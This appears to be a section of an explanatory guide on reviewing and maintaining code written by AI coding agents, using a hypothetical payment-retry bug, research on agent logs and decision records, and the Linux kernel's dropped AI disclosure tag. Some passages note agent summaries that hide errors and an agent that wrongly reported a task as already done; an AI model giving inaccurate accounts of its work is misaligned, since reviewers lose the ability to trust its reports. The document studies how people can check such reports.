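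In the three user studies in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), people checking agents at other kinds of work missed errors and felt overwhelmed by long lists of steps. Summaries shortened the lists but could hide the agent's errors. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026) reports that a display designed to help those participants find errors raised their confidence more than their accuracy. A log could therefore make a human reviewer more confident in a wrong verdict, and a study that only asked reviewers how useful they found the log would not detect this.

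A team could run its own small trial using finished changes with known bugs, along with some correct ones. Every reviewer would get the diff and the original request. For each change, half of the reviewers would also get the agent's messages, and the groups would swap for the next one. The team would record the bugs found, the false alarms and the minutes spent. Giving everyone the request would close the gap in Luo and colleagues' comparison.

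### An order of work for a reviewer

No study has tested the following procedure as a whole, but the results above support its parts.

1. Read the original request and list what it requires and what it leaves open. Farrag's results show how easily a reviewer approves a clear design that breaks an agreement.
2. Review the diff and the surrounding code without the log, and write down any concerns. In Luo and colleagues' study, this found problems that reviewers with the map had missed.
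3. Read the messages from the user and the agent, skipping tool output. Mark assumptions, rejected alternatives, guesses, and tests that failed before a repair.
4. Turn the most important marks into questions, each with a place in the code, a counterexample and a check. Ten is a reasonable limit, since the map method used the same one.
5. Run the checks on the final version. If a new test is meant to prove that a bug is gone, first make sure that it fails on the old code.
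6. Open tool calls and their output only to answer a specific question, such as which test files ran. Compare any claim in the agent's report that decides whether to merge with this evidence.
7. Report the problem in the code and include the result of the check. A bad plan that led to correct code doesn't need a comment.

The order of steps 2 and 3 is a matter of judgement. Reading the code first should make it harder for the agent's account to steer the reviewer, but there is little evidence for this. Code-first scrutiny had the lowest average recall of the four alternatives Luo and colleagues tested, and Farrag's reviewers found almost as many visible defects with the conversation as without it. Both experiments used AI reviewers, and human reviewers may respond differently.

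The reviewer can stop after step 2 if the change is small, easy to undo and covered by good tests. Step 3 is worth doing when the request left a design choice to the agent, when the change is risky or when part of the diff is puzzling. A team that uses AI reviewers can run one review with the diff and the request and another with the agent's messages, then merge the comments. It can reserve the evidence-linked map for changes such as the payment fix, where a missed bug would be expensive.

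## Maintaining agent-written code later

A reviewer sees a change while the developer who requested it still remembers the session, but a maintainer may open the file a year later, when that developer has moved to another team. Suppose the payment fix went live with its flaw. In October 2027, some customers complain that they paid twice while the provider was slow. A developer called Ben proposes a database lock on the order, the design that the agent rejected in round 3. Ben has to find out why the code was written this way, decide whether to change it, trace the double charges to their origin and hand the work to an agent.

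### Finding out why a line exists

Ben wants to tidy up the function first, and he wonders what `if result.succeeded` is for. A commit message in the Lore format would give the reason, and the Agent Trace lookup would lead him to the failed test in round 4. *Reproducibility in the Age of Agentic AI* (Barba, 2026) says that without such a record, a maintainer can't tell whether a convention was deliberate, so they either keep it without understanding it or drop it and run into the problem it prevented.

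If Ben deletes the condition, the damage is limited because the test for declined cards fails again, as it did in round 4. For the functions that matter most, Barba recommends characterization tests, which record what trusted code does now. Someone still has to check that the recorded behaviour is intended. An agent asked to write such a test for two overlapping payment requests would record two charges as the expected result.

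A maintainer can also have a model explain old code. According to Linux Stans' *Linux Kernel Quits Making Devs Admit AI Use. Linus Explains*, Linus Torvalds, who leads Linux kernel development, did this after getting a bug report about code too obscure for him to follow. A test program confirmed the reported bug and found three more, all dating from 2013. A model's explanations can work well for questions about what code does, but a model that reads only `charge` can't recover the argument against the lock.

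### Deciding whether to change it

The commit message lists the lock as rejected because it "holds a connection while the provider answers". That gives Ben a condition to check. On average, the number of connections the lock would tie up is:

connections held ≈ payments per second × seconds until the provider answers

With five payments per second and a provider that takes eight seconds, the lock would hold about 40 connections. If the server has 30, other requests would have to wait. If the provider now answers in half a second, the lock would hold two or three. Ben should measure this when the provider is slow, because that is when the app retries. Retries that are waiting would hold connections too.

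Barba's sample decision record includes a reason a maintainer can check in the same way. A program that solves large systems of equations stores its matrices in a compressed format because memory ran short on grids above 512³. The record lists three alternatives and an objection to each, such as slower multiplication or an extra dependency. A maintainer who works with smaller grids can see that the main reason no longer applies.

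The payment record could also mislead Ben, because it leaves out overlapping requests. If he took "rejected" to mean the matter was settled, he would leave the bug in place. He should run the test with two overlapping requests, confirm that it fails, and then compare the lock with other repairs, such as marking a key as "in progress". Without any record, he might add the lock, see every test pass, and learn about the problem with connections only when the provider next slows down.

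### Tracing a defect to an instruction

In the session that produced the key lookup, the opening request doesn't cover overlapping retries, but that alone doesn't prove its wording caused the defect.

Ullrich, Siebert and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Trajectories as Evidence for Software Quality Assurance*, propose using trajectories to investigate such problems, together with the specification, the agent's instructions and the code. They work at Fraunhofer IESE, a German research institute for software engineering. They point out that different causes call for different corrections. For the double charges, the possibilities include:

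| Possible cause | What to look for | Correction |
|---|---|---|
| The request was ambiguous | Whether it covers a retry that overlaps with the first request | State the rule in the specification |
| The agent lacked information | Whether the project describes the app's retries in a file that the agent never opened | Tell agents to read that file before changing payment code |
| The tests shared the agent's assumption | Whether any test sends overlapping requests | Require such a test for payment code |

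More than one of these can be true. Ullrich and colleagues describe a similar problem in a project that is moving more than a million lines of code from COBOL, an old business language, to Java. The agents can query a graph of the old code, and automatic checks compare the old and new behaviour. If the two differ, the recorded queries could help show whether an agent overlooked the old behaviour, misunderstood it or implemented it wrongly, but they aren't enough on their own to determine which explanation is right.

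The proposal is a workshop discussion paper and contains no measurements. Ullrich and colleagues say that nobody has established when a reader can reliably recover important decisions from a trajectory, when the evidence supports a causal explanation, or whether the resulting corrections improve later software. To choose which decisions to examine, they suggest considering a decision's impact, its scope, the uncertainty of its evidence, and the effort needed to reverse or validate it, but they leave open how to combine these factors.

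They also ask when simpler methods are enough. A test with overlapping requests would have revealed the defect in the payment code without any trajectory. Ben can also repair the function without the trajectory, but he can't tell which instruction to change, so another agent may make the same mistake elsewhere.

### Handing the work to another agent

Follow-up work often starts days later in a new session, according to the Soei study. Ben's agent also starts this way, so it has no information about the lock unless the earlier decision comes from the repository, the harness or Ben.

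*Context-Augmented Code Generation* (Dillon and Varanasi, 2026) tests whether agents follow a team's decisions more often when they can look them up. Both authors work for Brief, the company whose retrieval product they tested. They built a web application for the experiment, stored 15 invented team decisions in Brief and chose eight programming tasks. Each task involved two or three decisions, each worth one to three points, for a total of 41 points across all eight tasks.

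One task was to add a button for exporting data. An agent earned three points for wrapping the export in the team's audit function, two for using the approved date picker instead of an outdated one, and one for the right button style. A program searched each change for code patterns that showed whether the agent had complied, and a reviewer checked the results without knowing which setup had produced the change.

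Claude Code scored 19 of 41 points (46%) with access to the code alone and 39 (95%) with Brief. The "49%" in the paper's title is the difference in percentage points. Each figure averages three runs per task.

In the paper's abstract, Dillon and Varanasi report that the agent without Brief followed every decision visible in the code. Their own tables contradict this. Adding up the points by how visible each decision was gives:

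| Could the agent find the decision in the code? | Points available | Points lost without Brief |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | 18 | 5 |
| Partly | 18 | 12 |
| No | 5 | 5 |

Only two decisions were completely absent from the code, so most of the gain came from decisions that the agent could have found there, at least in part. In one task, the agent was supposed to make an endpoint return a long list of users in pages. It found existing functions for this, concluded that the work was already done and changed nothing.

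Besides supplying decisions, Brief wrote a specification with acceptance criteria before the coding began and answered questions during the work. Dillon and Varanasi acknowledge that they can't separate the effects of these functions. Their list of differences omits the time limit, which was 30 minutes with Brief and five without. Runs without Brief averaged about 5.1 minutes, so the five-minute limit may have cut some of them short.

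The test also favoured Brief because it scored the same decisions that the researchers had stored in Brief. Dillon and Varanasi call the test a proof of concept and name the lack of stronger comparisons as its most important limitation. A team could easily run a stronger comparison by putting its decisions in a text file and telling the agent to read the file before planning.

The experiment treated every stored decision as correct and current, so it also did not test whether following a decision was the right thing to do. If Ben's agent found the old entry against the lock and followed it, the agent would score well on such a test, but customers would still pay twice.

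Other claims about reuse have less evidence. In a post supporting Cursor's Agent Trace, the agent company Cognition predicts that access to old conversations will make later agents more accurate and cheaper to run, but it gives no measurements.

### When the code changes and the record doesn't

Suppose Ben's measurements favour the lock and he adds it. The project now contains several records from 2026 that differ from the code:

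| Record | What it contains | Effect after the change |
|---|---|---|
| Transcript | The agent's argument against a lock | Still accurate as history |
| Commit message | The lock, listed as rejected | Still accurate as history, but easy to mistake for current advice |
| Decision log | "Use the request key, without a lock" | Wrong until someone marks it as superseded |
| Instruction file | "Don't use database locks in payment code" | An agent may remove the lock during unrelated work |

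The instruction file carries the greatest risk, because agents read files such as `AGENTS.md` or `CLAUDE.md` at the start of every session and nothing fails when such a file goes out of date. By contrast, if an agent removes the lock without adding another safeguard, the overlapping-request test fails the next time someone runs it.

A record can also go stale without any change to the code. For example, the argument about connections weakens if the provider becomes faster. A decision record should therefore include the condition the choice depends on, preferably with a measurement and its date. It can also name the files and tests it concerns. A script could then show the record to anyone who changes those files, and the developer could confirm or replace it in the same commit.

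### Whole transcripts or short records

Barba argues for keeping the decision, the reason and the tests but not the transcript, because long sessions consist largely of dead ends and false starts, and documenting every prompt would be unmanageable. The developer can run a command to have an agent draft the short records, and then correct them. Barba acknowledges the danger that people will approve drafts they don't understand, leaving records that don't reflect anything they know.

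juri.dev's *Your agent sessions are more important than your Git history* makes the opposite case. The author warns that decision records go out of date if agents don't keep them in sync with the code, and would rather keep whole sessions and make them searchable. A colleague could then resume the session behind a change, even in another harness. The author is helping to build Polygraph, a product that does this. The post also quotes Thomas Dohmke, the head of Entire, who calls session logs the second most important artefact in software development after code.

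Neither position is backed by measurements, and the payment example partly supports each. Ben needs to know about two dead ends, the failed test and the rejected lock, and a good short record would let him read about both in a minute. But it would probably omit the overlapping requests, since its author hadn't thought of them. The transcript shows that the agent tested only requests sent one after the other, which could help Ben work out how the bug got through.

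Resuming the old session would also give Ben's agent that detail, but it would bring in the rest of the log too, including a description of `charge` that may no longer match the code. A sensible compromise is for agents to read the short records by default and for the team to keep transcripts for investigations, for as long as its retention limit allows.

### What open-source projects ask contributors to disclose

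Open-source maintainers often look after code from people they have never met, and may not see any of the agent session that produced it. Some projects therefore require contributors to disclose AI use.

The Linux kernel introduced such a rule in early 2026. Contributors had to add an `Assisted-by` trailer with the tool and the model version, in a format reproduced in *Guidance for AI tools and developers using AI assistance*:

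```text
Assisted-by: Claude:claude-3-opus coccinelle sparse
```

The last two words are the names of code analysis tools. The rule also made a person responsible for the whole contribution. That person had to review all the generated code and add a `Signed-off-by` line, which certifies their right to submit it. AI agents were not allowed to add that line.

On 8 October 2026, about 30 kernel developers met in Prague and agreed to drop the `Assisted-by` requirement. Linux Stans reports that a patch removing it from the documentation followed the next day and that developers were still discussing the change on 16 October. The duty to review and sign off remains. Maintainers still want to know how a patch was made, and those at the meeting suggested explaining this in the cover letter, the email that introduces a set of patches.

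The main reason was that few people complied. Of 18,533 changes in the development cycle for version 7.3, only 1,884 (10.2%) carried the tag. One maintainer guessed that about 90% of contributors now use language models. The share of changes written with their help is unknown. If it was half and every tag was correct, 44% of the untagged changes would also have involved AI, so a maintainer could infer very little from a missing tag.

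Even a correct tag doesn't identify the lines the model wrote, the request it received or the checks it ran. The tag could be the same whether the model designed the whole change or only corrected the comments. Jori Koolstra, quoted by Stoakes (2026) on the kernel mailing list, argued that reviewers need to know what the model was used for. Brauner (2026), in *[PATCH] coding-assistants*, proposed shortening the tag to `Assisted-by: LLM`, because model names advertised commercial products and added little. But if a model turns out to make a particular mistake, its name in the tag lets maintainers search for other changes made with it.

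Laurent Pinchart, a kernel developer, objected to removing the tag without a replacement. He argued that a rule sets expectations even if some people ignore it, and he feared contributors would push back when maintainers asked about AI. Torvalds replied that he expects people to understand what they are doing, whatever tools they use. That standard helps a later maintainer only if the contributor is still around and remembers the reasons.

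*Corporate Linux* (LPAR blog, 2026) objects that nobody will be able to tell whether generated code caused a later defect. The tag was already unreliable for that because so many people left it out. However, the cover letter is an email that doesn't automatically become part of the Git history, so moving the information there means that a maintainer who starts from `git blame` may have to search the mailing list for it.

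Other projects have chosen different rules. NetBSD, an operating system, has banned AI-generated code since 2024, and System76 has banned AI content from its COSMIC desktop, according to ixbt.com's *Линус Торвальдс отменил обязательную маркировку ИИ-кода в Linux* (2026). Hackaday's *New Linux Kernel Rules Put The Onus On Humans* (2026) reports that Mesa, a graphics library, requires contributors to understand any generated code they submit. A ban can't guarantee that a project contains no generated code, since it depends on contributors' honesty, as labeling does.

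Torvalds's own disclosure in October was more useful than a tag. He wrote in the description of a set of patches for reading files faster that, under his direction, Claude Code had produced the code, the test programs, the review and the first draft of the text. A later maintainer can infer that the tests may share the code's assumptions, and write an independent test before relying on them.
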